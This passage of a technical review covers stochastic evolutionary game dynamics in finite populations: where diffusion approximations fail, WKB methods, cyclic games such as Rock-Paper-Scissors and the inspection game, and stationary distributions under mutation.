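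For the local update process, G(z) = 2N·(w/Δ_max)·(π_A − π_B). The population size N and selection intensity w appear only as a product, so a population of 100 with w = 0.1 has the same curve φ(x) as a population of 10,000 with w = 0.001. Geneticists had long known this about genes with a fixed advantage.

If the payoff difference is constant, the integral gives

φ(x) = (1 − e^(−2sNx)) / (1 − e^(−2sN)), where s = w(π_A − π_B)/Δ_max.

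The relative bias s is the net flow T+ − T− divided by the total flow T+ + T−. For the lone defector among ten individuals with w = 0.1, this formula gives 14.04%, which is also the exact result. There is no obvious reason for a large-population approximation to be this accurate at N = 10. Traulsen, Pacheco and Imhof (2006), in *Stochasticity and evolutionary stability*, called the agreement remarkable and showed that it holds generally under weak selection. The approximation is also accurate for times. Without selection, a strategy that starts with half of a population of 100 and eventually takes over does so in 139 generations according to the diffusion formula and 138 according to the exact one.

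In a coordination game, a rare strategy cannot take over under the replicator equation, but selection can favour its takeover under the one-third rule. These seemingly contradictory results are limits of the same formula.

When N·w is much smaller than 1, the exponential in S(x) is nearly a straight line, and the integral becomes

φ(x) ≈ x + (N·w/3Δ_max)·x(1 − x)·[(a − b − c + d)(1 + x) + 3(b − d)].

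In a coordination game, the bracket is positive if x* is below (1 + x)/3. For a single newcomer in a large population, x is almost zero, so the threshold is about one third. This is the one-third rule. It also holds for any fixed number of newcomers, since their share is still close to zero. For a strategy that starts with half the population, the threshold is one half.

When N·w is much larger than 1, a newcomer has to spread against selection until it reaches x*, and S(1) grows exponentially, so selection never favours its takeover. In the coordination game where players earn 2 if their strategies match and 1 if they differ, x* is one half. With w = 0.1 and A starting at 45%, A takes over in about 38% of runs in a population of 100, but in only 0.08% in a population of 10,000. The second result is close to the replicator prediction that A always loses from that starting point.

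Between the two limits, no single threshold applies to all games, because whether selection favours a lone A depends on the payoffs as well as on x*. For the coordination game with x* = 2/9, the formula puts the threshold at N·β ≈ 46 under the Fermi process. The exact calculation for 100 individuals gave β ≈ 0.42, or N·β ≈ 42, so the estimate is about 10% too high at that size. By this estimate, selection with β = 0.01 favours a lone A in a population of 1,000 and opposes it in a population of 10,000.

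"Weak selection" and "large population" cannot be judged separately. *Evolution of social behaviors in noisy environments* (2025), a paper about randomly changing payoffs, drops the random term when √(1/N) is much smaller than the selection strength s. This condition compares selection with chance over roughly one generation. To determine which strategy eventually wins, it is enough that N·s is large, which happens in much smaller populations. With s = 0.03, N·s passes 1 at about 33 individuals, whereas √(1/N) falls below s only at about 1,100.

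Sample and Allen proved for the Moran process that, in the limits of weak selection and large population size, A newcomers do better against B than B newcomers do against A if a + b > c + d. This holds whichever limit is taken first.

### Where the diffusion formula fails

In the 2005 game, the error is clearest in the probability that a lone cooperator takes over. In a large population with w = 0.9, the relative bias against the cooperator is 0.3, so the exact ratio of steps down to steps up is 1.3/0.7. With N = 100, this gives a takeover probability of 1.1 × 10⁻²⁷. The diffusion formula gives 7.2 × 10⁻²⁷, which is 6.4 times the exact value.

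The cause is a logarithm. To take over, the cooperator needs a net gain at every composition, and each one multiplies its chance by (1 − s)/(1 + s). In the exponent this is ln[(1 + s)/(1 − s)] per individual. The diffusion formula has 2s in its place. The series

ln[(1 + s)/(1 − s)] = 2s + 2s³/3 + 2s⁵/5 + …

shows that the two are close when s is small. At s = 0.3 they are 0.619 and 0.6, a difference of 3%. But the difference accumulates over a hundred individuals, to 1.9 in the exponent, and e^1.9 is 6.7. (A small error in the factor in front of the exponential brings this down to 6.4.)

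The table gives the diffusion result for a lone disadvantaged mutant divided by the exact one.

| Relative bias s | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.20 |
| 0.1 | 1.07 | 1.9 | about 800 |
| 0.3 | 6.4 | 180 million | 5 × 10⁸² |

At a fixed selection strength s, the large-population approximation becomes less accurate as the population size N grows. The leading error in the formula's exponent is 2N·s³/3, so the formula is reliable only if s is well below N^(−1/3), which is about 0.2 for 100 individuals and 0.01 for a million.

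The diffusion formula has little error for a lone defector in the same game. At any large N, it gives the defector a 45.1% chance of taking over, compared with 46.2% from the exact formula. The outcome depends on the first few copying events, so an error can't build up over a long chain of steps.

When the payoff difference is constant, the diffusion formula for the local update process is identical to the exact formula for the Fermi process with β = 2w/Δ_max. Under strong selection, it therefore gives the result for the Fermi process instead of the local update process.

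For a single newcomer, it makes no practical difference whether a chance is 1 or 7 in 10²⁷. The error matters when only a rare event can end a long-lasting state, as in coexistence games. If individuals earn 1 when their strategies match and 2 when they differ, and w = 0.5 under local update, the diffusion equation underestimates how long coexistence lasts by a factor of about 3 with 100 individuals and about 100,000 with 1,000.

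Doering, Sargsyan and Sander, in *Extinction times for birth-death processes*, analysed the same failure in a model of an infection that people can catch again after recovering. With 1,000 people and an infection far above the threshold for persistence, the Fokker-Planck equation underestimated the time to extinction by a factor of about ten million. They found the same N^(−1/3) condition, and they point out that earlier numerical work on a similar ecological model had seemed to confirm the diffusion method only because all its examples were close to the threshold.

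Doering and colleagues argue that altering a(x) and b(x) to correct the exponent cannot work in general. The diffusion equation is meant to describe both the extinction time and the population's fluctuations before extinction, but adjusting it to give the correct extinction time makes its description of the fluctuations incorrect.

### A method for rare events

The remedy that does work is to leave the Fokker-Planck equation out and approximate the master equation directly. Mobilia and Assaf (2009), in *Fixation in Evolutionary Games under Non-Vanishing Selection*, adapted a technique from quantum mechanics known as WKB, after Gregor Wentzel, Hendrik Kramers and Léon Brillouin. For a coexistence game it goes as follows:

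1. Assume that the population has settled near x* and that the probability of finding it at share x has the form e^(−N·S(x) − S₁(x)), with smooth functions S and S₁. (This S is not the integral in the diffusion formula.)
2. Put this into the master equation and keep the largest terms. The steps of one individual stay intact, and the result is S′(x) = −ln(T+/T−), with the logarithm in its proper place.
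3. Collect the terms that are smaller by a factor of N. They determine S₁, which supplies the factor in front of the exponential.
4. Near x = 0 and x = 1 the form breaks down because so few individuals are left. Solve the master equation there separately, using the fact that T+ and T− are almost proportional to the number of remaining users, and join the solutions.

The rate at which populations reach either end gives the time to extinction and the chance of each outcome. A similar calculation gives the fixation probability for coordination games.

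Mobilia and Assaf compared their formula and the diffusion approximation with numerical solutions of the master equation for the Moran process. In a coordination game with a = 4, b = 0.2, c = 0.3, d = 3.8 and N = 100, their formula was almost indistinguishable from the numerical solutions at both w = 0.1 and w = 0.75. The diffusion result was off by about 7% for small starting shares at w = 0.1, and exponentially wrong at w = 0.75. The comparison was slightly unfair to the diffusion method because they used a common simplification that replaces G with a straight line through the balance point. For the Moran process, this version needs w to be well below N^(−1/2), which is stricter than requiring w to be well below N^(−1/3).

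Assaf and Mobilia (2010), in *Large Fluctuations and Fixation in Evolutionary Games*, tested both the simplified and the full diffusion formulas. The full formula was more accurate, but its results still moved further from the exact values as the selection intensity w or the population size N increased. They also applied their own method to the local update process with payoffs a = 0.2, b = c = 0.9 and d = 0.1, and the predicted extinction times matched numerical results over a range of population sizes and selection intensities.

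The Fermi process is an exception. Its ratio T+/T− is an exponential of the payoff difference, so the logarithm is linear and happens to equal the linear expression in the simplified diffusion formula. Assaf and Mobilia regard this match as a coincidence without general implications. It explains why earlier papers on the Fermi process reported such good agreement with diffusion formulas even under fairly strong selection, and that agreement is therefore weak evidence that the formulas would work for other copying rules.

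The WKB method requires N·w to be much larger than 1, but the diffusion formula works when it is not. In a population of 1,000, the diffusion formula is reliable for biases up to a few per cent, and WKB can be used above about that level. For two strategies, the exact sums can be used to check both approximations, and WKB is mainly useful for seeing how the answer depends on the payoffs.

### Whether the infinite population has the right ending

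Even a perfect approximation of the finite process leaves open whether a large population ends up where the replicator equation predicts. Chalub and Souza (2026), in *Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics*, give an almost complete answer for the Moran process. They let selection weaken as the population grows, but slowly enough that N·w still goes to infinity. They call the two models compatible if each stable state of the replicator equation corresponds to a range of starting shares over which the fixation probability is practically constant.

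Dominance games pass this test, as do coordination games, where the fixation probability jumps from almost 0 to almost 1 at x*. Coexistence games pass only if x* is exactly one half.

This happens because the final winner depends on the payoff difference added up over all compositions. When the difference is linear, the range where A is ahead outweighs the range where B is ahead whenever x* is above one half, and N multiplies this imbalance in the exponent. For example, x* is 0.55 when a = d = 1, b = 1.55 and c = 1.45. Under the Fermi process with β = 1, if a population starts near the balance point, A eventually wins in 91% of cases with 50 individuals and in more than 99% with 100. With 200 individuals, B wins about once in 19,000. The same balance explains the threshold of one half that Sample and Allen found for single newcomers when the population becomes large before selection becomes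 weak.

Chalub and Souza also asked which games would make the finite population compatible when x* is not one half. The stretches below and above x* must balance, which requires a nonlinear payoff difference, and games with more than two players can have one. Three players are enough if x* lies between one third and two thirds. As x* approaches 0 or 1, the required number of players grows without limit.

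This result concerns only which strategy eventually fixes, and in a coexistence game with large N·w, fixation takes exponentially long. Until then the population fluctuates around x*, wherever x* lies, as the replicator equation predicts. Chalub and Souza suggest that the effect may help explain why large natural populations have less genetic diversity than neutral theory predicts. That seems doubtful for this mechanism alone, since increasing N·w makes the winning strategy more predictable but also delays its fixation. They also note that the condition is fragile, because even the slightest change in payoffs moves x* away from one half.

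### More than two strategies

With three or more strategies there are no exact sums to use, so the stochastic differential equation becomes useful for calculation. Traulsen and colleagues showed in 2006 that the same derivation works for any number of strategies. Under local update, the random change in the share of strategy k has variance x_k(1 − x_k)/N per generation. The changes in two shares x_j and x_k have covariance −x_j·x_k/N, which is negative because every user that one strategy gains is a user that another loses.

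To simulate the equation, a computer has to turn independent random numbers into changes with these correlations. Traulsen and colleagues derived a closed-form way to do this in 2012 for three strategies without mutation. With more than three, it usually has to be done numerically at every step, which takes time that grows with the cube of the number of strategies. That time does not depend on population size, whereas the time needed to simulate every copying event individually grows roughly as N². For a three-strategy game with 10,000 individuals, event-by-event simulation took 1,418 hours and the stochastic equation 49 minutes, with matching results. In small populations with many strategies, event-by-event simulation is faster.

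With mutation, the continuous equation can again fail when few individuals use a strategy. It allows a strategy's share to be 0.003 in a population of 100, about a third of an individual. A real population has either one user or none, and if it has none, the strategy can return only by mutation. When the mutation rate is above 1/N, this happens quickly, and the 2012 comparison found excellent agreement with simulations. Below 1/N, strategies are missing for long periods and the equation gives inaccurate average shares, with larger errors as mutation becomes rarer. At such rates, more than two strategies are seldom present at once, so the exact two-strategy formulas become useful again.

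## Simulations of strategies that beat each other in a circle

With two strategies, the number of A users moves along a line. To get from three users to seven, it has to pass through four, five and six, and the exact formulas for takeover probabilities and times rely on this. With three strategies, the composition takes two numbers to describe and moves around a triangle, where many routes lead from one point to another. Two populations that evolve together, such as males and females with two strategies each, also take two numbers to describe and can follow many routes. The formulas no longer apply in these cases, so much of the evidence comes from simulation.

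The loss matters most in cyclic games, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Under the replicator equation, the population in such a game can follow the same closed path forever. Chance, or a small change in how individuals copy, can turn that path into an inward or outward spiral, so the equation alone does not determine whether the strategies coexist.

### The cost of exact answers

Even without a formula, a computer can find the exact mean times by solving the recursive equations, which still hold. There is one linear equation per composition, and the large number of equations makes it difficult to solve them all together.

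| Setting | Compositions, N = 100 | Compositions, N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Two strategies | 101 | 1,001 |
| Three strategies | 5,151 | 501,501 |
| Two populations of size N, two strategies each | 10,201 | 1,002,001 |
| Two strategies on a network | up to 10³⁰ | up to 10³⁰¹ |

On a network it matters who uses which strategy, and not just how many do, which is why the last row is so large.

*Computation and Simulation of Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations* (Hindersin, Wu and colleagues, 2019) examines how much computation these calculations need. For two strategies, a program that directly follows the formula for the conditional fixation time needs about N³ operations, or a billion for 1,000 individuals. Reusing intermediate results reduces this to a multiple of N. Solving a general system of equations takes a number of operations that grows with the cube of the number of compositions.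 A desktop computer can handle 5,151 compositions in seconds, but storing the full table of transition probabilities for 501,501 would take about two terabytes. Most entries in that table are zero, because one copying event leads to at most six new compositions, so methods that skip the zeros can handle much larger systems.

Simulation works for any game and any number of strategies, but its running time depends on the game. By the rule Hindersin and colleagues use, estimating a fixation probability of about 0.2 to within 0.1, with at most a 1% chance of a larger error, takes 1,600 runs. Reducing the margin to 0.01 takes 160,000 runs. These numbers do not depend on population size, but the length of each run does, and in a coexistence game a single run may never finish. Programs can save time by randomly drawing the length of each stretch in which nothing changes, instead of simulating it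 step by step.

### The Battle of the Sexes

In their 2005 paper, Traulsen and colleagues simplified Dawkins's payoffs so that whatever one sex gains the other loses:

| | Coy female | Fast female |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful male | male +1, female −1 | male −1, female +1 |
| Philanderer | male −1, female +1 | male +1, female −1 |

Economists know this game as Matching Pennies. The balance point moves from the five eighths and five sixths of Dawkins's version to one half for each sex. Let x be the share of faithful males and y the share of coy females. The quantity

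H = −x(1 − x)·y(1 − y)

measures how far the populations are from balance. It is −1/16 at the balance point and rises to 0 when either sex loses a strategy. Under the standard replicator equation H never changes, so the populations circle.

Traulsen and colleagues computed the average change in H over one time step for populations with equal numbers of males and females, at w = 0.3, averaging over ten million realisations. Under the local update process, the change was positive at every population size and shrank towards zero as population size grew. Every finite population therefore spirals outward on average until one sex loses a strategy. Under the Moran process, the change was positive in small populations but negative above a critical size, where populations spiral inward on average. This critical size was smaller when selection was stronger.

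Claussen (2007), in *Drift reversal in asymmetric coevolutionary conflicts*, derived both results by calculation. Under local update, selection changes x(1 − x) and y(1 − y) by equal and opposite proportions at every composition, so their product changes only by chance. A random step of 1/N up or down lowers each factor on average, because its curve bends downwards. If each time step contains one encounter among males and one among females, the product loses on average a fraction 2/N² of its value per step, or 2/N per generation. With 100 individuals of each sex, that is 2% per generation, so the average product halves about every 35 generations, however strong selection is.

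Averaged over all compositions, the change in H is 1/(18N²) per time step. Claussen proved that this average is the same for the Fermi process and for any other smooth rule that depends only on the payoff difference between two individuals. This average outward drift is hardly noticeable in a single large population. In Claussen's simulation of 10,000 males and 10,000 females under local update, H rose and fell without a visible trend for thousands of generations.

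For the Moran process, Claussen found a critical size of about

N = 25/w²

individuals of each sex under weak selection. The formula gives 2,500 at w = 0.1 and 278 at w = 0.3. It treats the baseline fitness 1 − w as if it were 1, and keeping the true baseline in Claussen's integral lowers the two numbers to about 2,000 and 130. Even above the critical size, coexistence is not permanent. With a Fokker-Planck equation for the same game, *Anomalous finite-size effects in the Battle of the Sexes* (2007) shows that extinction always comes, although the mean wait can be extremely long.

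### Why speed matters when there are two populations

The adjusted replicator equation, the large-population limit of the Moran process, divides each sex's rate of change by that sex's average fitness. Suppose 80% of males are faithful and 80% of females are coy. Faithful males are fitter than the average male, so their share grows, moving away from the balance point. Coy females are less fit than the average female, so their share falls back towards it. The average payoff is 0.36 for males and −0.36 for females, so with w = 0.3 the average fitnesses are 0.81 and 0.59. Dividing by these fitnesses makes the females' return 36% faster, relative to the males' departure, than under the standard equation.

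A quarter of a cycle later, females are moving away from balance and have the higher average payoff, while males are returning. In this game the sex that is moving away always has the higher average payoff, so dividing by average payoff always slows the departure and speeds up the return. This bends the path inward. Rescaling time cannot undo the effect, because it would change the speed of both sexes by the same factor, while the division changes them by different factors.

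The inward pull comes only from the difference between the two average fitnesses, which itself depends on w. The pull is therefore proportional to w², whereas ordinary selection is proportional to w. This explains the square in the formula for the critical size. Claussen also tried a simplified Moran process, in which an individual's success depends on its payoff minus the population average instead of its fitness divided by the average. The reversal disappeared, because subtracting one strategy's rate from the other's cancels the average.

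In the Battle of the Sexes with these payoffs, coexistence in a large finite population requires a process that uses the average payoff nonlinearly. Claussen concluded from these results that the requirement holds in general, but Rock-Paper-Scissors is a counterexample.

### Rock-Paper-Scissors

Most of this literature uses a version of the game in which a win has a payoff of 1, a loss −s and a tie 0. A large s favours the most common strategy, because individuals who use it mostly tie and so avoid losses. When s is small, occasional wins matter more, which favours rare strategies. Under the replicator equation, the population spirals in to equal shares when s is below 1, circles when s = 1, and spirals out towards the edges of the triangle when s is above 1.

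Claussen and Traulsen (2008) studied the inward spiral in a finite population in *Cyclic dominance and biodiversity in well-mixed populations*. They used the product of the three strategies' shares, xyz, which is 1/27 when the shares are equal and 0 when any strategy is extinct.

1. Selection makes each share grow at a rate w times its payoff advantage over the average. The product therefore grows at w times the sum of the three advantages, which works out as w(1 − s)(1 − 3q), where q = xy + yz + zx.
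2. Chance lowers the product by 3/N of its value per generation, for the same reason as in the Battle of the Sexes.

For local update, the expected growth rate of the product per generation is therefore

w(1 − s)(1 − 3q) − 3/N.

(Claussen and Traulsen write the rule without Δ_max, so w here stands for w/Δ_max in the notation of the earlier sections.) The factor 1 − 3q is zero when the shares are equal and approaches 1 near the corners of the triangle. Averaging the change over all compositions amounts to setting it to 1/7, and the two effects then cancel when

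N = 21 / (w(1 − s)).

With w = 0.3 and s = 0.5, the critical population size is 140. On average, smaller populations drift towards the edges and larger ones drift inward. The local update process uses no information about the average payoff, so the reversal of its drift contradicts Claussen's general conclusion. Rock-Paper-Scissors with s below 1 has an inward pull that does not depend on dividing by the average payoff.

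For the Moran process, Claussen and Traulsen give

N = 2 + 42 / (w(1 − s)),

or 282 for the same w and s. The doubling comes from the units of w and has little to do with the difference between local and global information. The same w tips a copying decision twice as far under local update as it does under the Moran or Fermi process, and the Fermi process has almost the same critical size as the Moran formula.

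Claussen and Traulsen derived this formula for a simplified Moran process that subtracts the average payoff, though Traulsen and Hauert quote it for the Moran process without qualification. Claussen and Traulsen computed the critical sizes of the full Moran and Fermi processes numerically. At w = 0.3, the full Moran process has a baseline fitness of 0.7, so payoffs have more influence, and the same averaging gives a critical size of about 210.

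None of these numbers marks a sharp boundary. The growth rate above is always negative at equal shares, where 1 − 3q is zero, so chance pushes even a huge population away from exact balance. It is positive near the corners even in much smaller populations. With w = 0.3 and s = 0.5, selection outweighs chance at shares of 80%, 10% and 10% in any population above 41. A population above the critical size therefore hovers at a distance from the balance point where the two effects roughly cancel. With 1,400 individuals, this is at shares of about 41%, 29% and 29%, and the strategies take turns being the most common. Claussen had already remarked that such a critical size could be defined in many ways, since the change is gradual.

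The pattern holds for any cyclic payoff table with a positive determinant, which in this version means s < 1. Using payoffs that biologists had estimated for three mating strategies of male side-blotched lizards, Claussen and Traulsen found that the critical population size could be as low as 20. Experiments with strains of the bacterium *E. coli* pointed to the unstable case.

### How long the cycle lasts

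The direction of the spiral describes a tendency, but coexistence depends on how long it takes for a strategy to die out. Once one strategy is gone, the contest soon ends. If rock disappears, for example, scissors almost always wins against paper, because only rock beats scissors.

Schütt and Claussen (2010), in *Mean extinction times in cyclic coevolutionary rock-paper-scissors dynamics*, measured the mean time to the first extinction in simulations of the local update, Moran and Fermi processes, with 1,000 runs for each combination of settings. They justify using simulations by saying that an exact solution is impossible. That is true of a closed formula, but solving the linear equations above would have given exact values for populations of a few hundred.

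At s = 1 the three processes had the same mean time, about

0.54·N² time steps,

with no dependence on the strength of selection. This is 54 generations for 100 individuals and 540 for 1,000. Payoffs in this case only move the population around the circle, and chance alone moves it outward. Three strategies without any payoff differences give nearly the same figure: with equal starting shares, the diffusion approximation puts their first extinction at 2·ln(4/3)·N², or 0.575·N². (Schütt and Claussen slowed the Moran process to half speed to make it comparable.)

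The other values of s gave the following results:

| Loss s | Replicator equation | Mean time to first extinction, in time steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | spirals inward | N² times a factor that grows exponentially with N |
| 1 | circles | about 0.54·N² |
| 1.2 | spirals outward | shorter than 0.54·N² |

All three processes followed this pattern, and the Moran process gave the strongest protection against extinction at s = 0.8. At weak selection, w = 0.05, the extinction times for s = 0.8 and 1.2 differed little from those for s = 1. The difference at s = 0.8 is small because the inward pull is too weak to delay extinction much in populations well below the critical size, which under local update is about 380 individuals for w = 0.5 but 3,800 for w = 0.05. Even when s is below 1, the time to lose a strategy is therefore proportional to N² in small populations, and it changes gradually to exponential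 growth as the population passes the critical size.

For s = 1.2, Schütt and Claussen propose a sum of two terms, one of them still proportional to N². In very large populations, the time to reach the edge should grow more slowly, roughly as N ln N time steps, because a small displacement from balance grows exponentially and reaches the edge in only about ln N generations. These two kinds of growth are hard to distinguish in simulations of moderate size.

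They also tried to predict the extinction times without simulation, by following the average change of the product xyz from step to step. This worked well for s = 1 and s = 1.2, but for s = 0.8 it worked only at weak selection and in populations that were not too large. Otherwise the calculated path comes to rest where the inward and outward effects cancel, and the predicted time is infinite. Extinction still happens in real populations, through rare random fluctuations that the average path leaves out. A Fokker-Planck equation that treats the triangle as a disc reproduced how the simulated times for the local update depended on N, s and w, although this kind of equation becomes unreliable for rare extinctions in large populations.

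Two recent papers show that how long the cycling lasts depends on whether a lost strategy can come back. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) reviews results for the May-Leonard model, a related ecological model of three competing species. Two random versions of the model provably lose a species in finite time, while a version in which extinct species can return, for instance by immigration, keeps cycling. *Dormancy stabilizes non-transitive competitive dynamics* (2026) models individuals that can lie dormant, as seeds do in soil, and rejoin the population later. In its Rock-Paper-Scissors simulations, chance ended the cycling after about 150 generations in medium-sized populations and in fewer than 50 in small ones. A strong seed bank made a population behave like a larger one, and the three strategies stayed close to a stable mixture.

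### Citizens and inspectors

The inspection game has the same circular structure as the Battle of the Sexes, but its two populations usually differ in size. Citizens choose whether to commit a crime, and inspectors choose whether to look for one. An undetected crime earns the citizen g, and a detected one earns g − p, where the penalty p is larger than g. Inspecting costs k and brings a reward r, larger than k, if there is a crime to find. Inspectors therefore do better by inspecting when crime is common. As inspection becomes common, citizens do better by obeying the law, and once nobody breaks the law, inspectors stop looking.

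At the balance point, a share k/r of citizens commit crimes and a share g/p of inspectors inspect. The crime rate depends only on the inspectors' payoffs, so raising the penalty reduces inspection but not crime. Theorists have long regarded this as a paradox. It persists under the replicator equation because the two shares circle around the balance point, and the crime rate averaged over a full cycle is again k/r.

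Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, simulated finite populations to see which strategy survives. At each time step, a random citizen and a random inspector play one round. A second citizen and a second inspector, who serve as models, also play one round. The first citizen and the first inspector then each copy the model from their own group with a probability proportional to the payoff difference, but only if the model did better. They ran the simulation 100,000 times for each setting, mostly with 1,000 citizens, 100 inspectors, r = 4, k = 1 and each group split evenly between its two strategies at the start.

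The size of the penalty now mattered. Crime almost always died out when the penalty was very high or barely above the gain from crime, but at moderate penalties it often took over the whole population. The closed paths of the replicator equation explain why crime died out at both extremes. With a high penalty, the path runs very close to zero crime, where chance easily removes the last criminals. With a low penalty, it runs close to full inspection, where chance eliminates the inspectors who do not inspect. Crime then slowly disappears because even a low penalty outweighs the gain.

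High penalties make the cycles wider, so almost every citizen may be a criminal at the peak, before crime dies out.

When there are very few inspectors, the penalty again stops mattering, and the outcome depends on how many citizens are criminals at the start. With k/r = 25%, if 10% of citizens start as criminals, inspecting isn't worthwhile, so the inspectors soon all stop. Citizens then learn that crime goes unpunished, and they tend to all end up as criminals. If 50% start as criminals, the inspectors all start inspecting, and crime tends to die out.

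This last result depends heavily on the assumption that one citizen and one inspector reconsider their strategies at every step. With 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors, each inspector therefore reconsiders ten times as often as each citizen. If everyone reconsidered equally often, the ratio of the two population sizes, which explains why inspectors always react first, would drop out of the replicator equations. Small groups would still lose a strategy to chance sooner than large ones.

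A larger weakness in the claim to have resolved the paradox is that the simulations stop when a strategy goes extinct, so nobody can reintroduce crime after it disappears. In a population without criminals, inspectors who don't inspect save the cost k and take over. A single citizen who then tries a crime earns g while everyone else earns nothing. The simulations show which strategy disappears first, but the long-run crime rate also depends on how often someone tries a strategy that nobody else is using.

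## Long-run calculations when new strategies keep appearing

In most real populations, someone will eventually try a strategy that nobody else is using. Models represent this as mutation, a random switch to another strategy regardless of payoffs. With mutation, no strategy is lost for good, and every takeover is eventually reversed. The population keeps returning to every possible composition, and the share of time it spends in each one settles at a value that does not depend on where it started. These shares make up the stationary distribution. A strategy dominates in the long run if the population uses it most of the time.

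### Mutation and random drift

In the Moran process, mutation enters at birth: with probability μ, the offspring uses the other strategy instead of its parent's. Without selection, the number of A users then rises from j to j + 1 with probability

T+(j) = (N − j) × [j(1 − μ) + (N − j)μ] / N²

and falls from j + 1 to j with probability

T−(j + 1) = (j + 1) × [(N − j − 1)(1 − μ) + (j + 1)μ] / N².

In the long run the population must go up from j to j + 1 as often as it comes back down. If ψ_j is the share of time with j users of A, this means

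ψ_j × T+(j) = ψ_{j+1} × T−(j + 1).

At the mutation rate μ = 1/(N + 2), T+(j) equals T−(j + 1) for every j, so the population spends the same time at every composition. Traulsen and colleagues derived this critical rate from the Fokker-Planck equation in 2006. The stationary distribution peaks in the middle above this rate and at the two ends, where everyone uses the same strategy, below it. In a population of 100, the critical rate is 1/102, or about one mutant per generation. For d strategies, it is 1/(N + d), where μ is the mutation rate from each strategy to each of the others.

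The balance condition gives a flat distribution at any population size. They expected one only in very large populations, because the distribution in their simulation with 100 individuals was slightly lower towards the ends. They put the critical rate at about 0.01, and if the simulation used that rounded value, the rounding alone would make the ends about 7% lower than the middle.

The critical rate marks a change in the shape of the distribution, and a population just below it is still mixed most of the time. Solving the balance condition for N = 100 gives the following:

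| Mutation rate μ | Share of time with only one strategy present |
|---|---|
| 1/102 (critical) | 2% |
| 0.005 | 11% |
| 0.001 | 61% |
| 0.0001 | 95% |

In the copying processes, the individual drawn for updating switches to a random strategy with probability μ and otherwise compares payoffs as before. Drift is half as fast as in the Moran process, so less mutation is needed to offset it. The critical mutation rate is 1/(2N + 1), about half the Moran value.

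### Mutation and selection

Traulsen and colleagues added selection with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperation costs 0.25 and gives the partner 1. They kept the mutation rate at 0.01 and compared two population sizes under the Moran process. With 50 individuals, the mutation rate is below the critical rate of about 0.02, and the most common composition at selection strength w = 0.2 is all defectors. With 10,000 individuals, the critical rate falls to about 0.0001, far below the mutation rate, and the most common composition is a mixture with about 14% cooperators, or 47% if selection is weak (w = 0.01).

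The small population gets a mutant every two generations on average, and most mutants disappear soon afterwards. The large one gets a hundred per generation and is never uniform. Its peak is where selection and mutation cancel, which follows from the replicator equation with mutation added. For the share x of cooperators, whose fitness is f_C against f_D for defectors and f̄ on average, the equation is

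ẋ = [x·f_C(1 − μ) + (1 − x)·f_D·μ] / f̄ − x.

At x = 0.14 and w = 0.2, selection lowers the share of cooperators by about 0.73 percentage points per generation, and mutation raises it by the same amount.

In a coexistence game, selection itself keeps the population mixed. One example is a Snowdrift game with the same benefit and cost, 200 individuals and μ = 0.01. The peak is close to one half when w = 0.01 and moves towards the balance point of 86% cooperators as selection gets stronger. The theoretical curves agreed with simulations of 100 million time steps in both games.

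Under the local update process, mutation adds a separate term that has nothing to do with payoffs:

ẋ = (w/Δ_max) × x(1 − x)(π_A − π_B) + μ(1 − 2x).

In the Moran process, by contrast, fitter individuals have more offspring and therefore more mutant offspring. Traulsen and colleagues pointed out that a rule using only payoff differences cannot in general reproduce the standard replicator equation with this kind of mutation at birth.

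### A chain between uniform populations

When mutation is very rare, each new strategy either dies out or takes over before the next one appears. The population is then almost always uniform, and over time it moves from one uniform state to another.

Start with everyone using B. A mutant that uses A appears with probability μ per time step and takes over with probability ρ_A, so the population jumps to all A with probability μρ_A. It jumps back with probability μρ_B. Over a long time, the jumps in the two directions must be equally frequent. If s_A and s_B are the shares of time in the two states, then s_B·μρ_A = s_A·μρ_B, and the mutation rate cancels:

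s_A = ρ_A / (ρ_A + ρ_B).

Fudenberg and Imhof (2006), in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*, proved that the rare-mutation calculation works for any number of strategies. It uses the fixation probability of each strategy against every other to find the share of time the population spends in each uniform state, where everyone plays the same strategy. These shares are set so that jumps into each state balance jumps out. Earlier methods for the same limit were general but laborious with more than two strategies. McAvoy (2015), in *Comment on "Imitation processes with small mutations"*, gave a second proof that covers a wider class of processes. *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games* (2015) extends the method to separate populations that play against each other, where one population at a time changes its strategy.

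In the local update Prisoner's Dilemma from the earlier sections, with w = 0.1 and ten individuals, a lone defector has a 14.0% chance of fixation and a lone cooperator has a 6.7% chance. The population therefore consists entirely of defectors 68% of the time. With 100 individuals, the figure is 99.9%.

Such lopsided results are common in large populations. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) proves that, for certain sets of two or three strategies in repeated games, the long-run cooperation rate under rare mutation tends to either 0 or 1 as the population grows.

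The overall mutation rate cancels, but differences between strategies do not. If defectors in the population of ten mutated twice as often as cooperators, they would hold it only 51% of the time. Fudenberg and Imhof illustrate how large this effect can be with three strategies under the Moran process, with fitness equal to payoff:

| | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 earns | 1 | 1 | 2 |
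| Strategy 2 earns | 0.1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Strategy 3 earns | 0.1 | 1 | 4 |

Each strategy does best against itself once everyone uses it, so the replicator equation would leave the population wherever it first settled. The chain gives these shares of time:

| Population | Mutation rates | Strategy 1 | Strategy 2 | Strategy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | equal | 72% | 6% | 22% |
| 50 | equal | 8% | 0% | 92% |
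| 10 | 2 mutates 100 times less often | 10% | 87% | 3% |
| 50 | 2 mutates 100 times less often | 8% | 0.4% | 91% |

In the small population, a strategy that its users rarely abandon by mistake can be the dominant one most of the time, even though it has a low chance of taking over. In the larger population, fixation probabilities differ by so many orders of magnitude that a hundredfold difference in mutation rates has little effect.

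### A public goods game that people can refuse

The best-known use of the chain is the model of voluntary cooperation in *Via Freedom to Coercion* (Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues, 2007). Five individuals at a time, drawn from a population of 100, can join a common project. Cooperators join and pay 1 into a pot, which is tripled and divided equally among all participants. Defectors join but pay nothing. Abstainers stay out and earn a safe income of 1. If only one individual wants to join, the project does not take place and that individual also earns 1.

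The long-run share of time the population spends at each strategy is easiest to calculate under the Fermi process with very strong selection, where individuals always copy a better strategy and never a worse one.

1. A lone defector among cooperators earns 2.4 against about 2 for the others, and it is certain to take over.
2. A lone abstainer among defectors earns 1 against 0, and it too is certain to take over.
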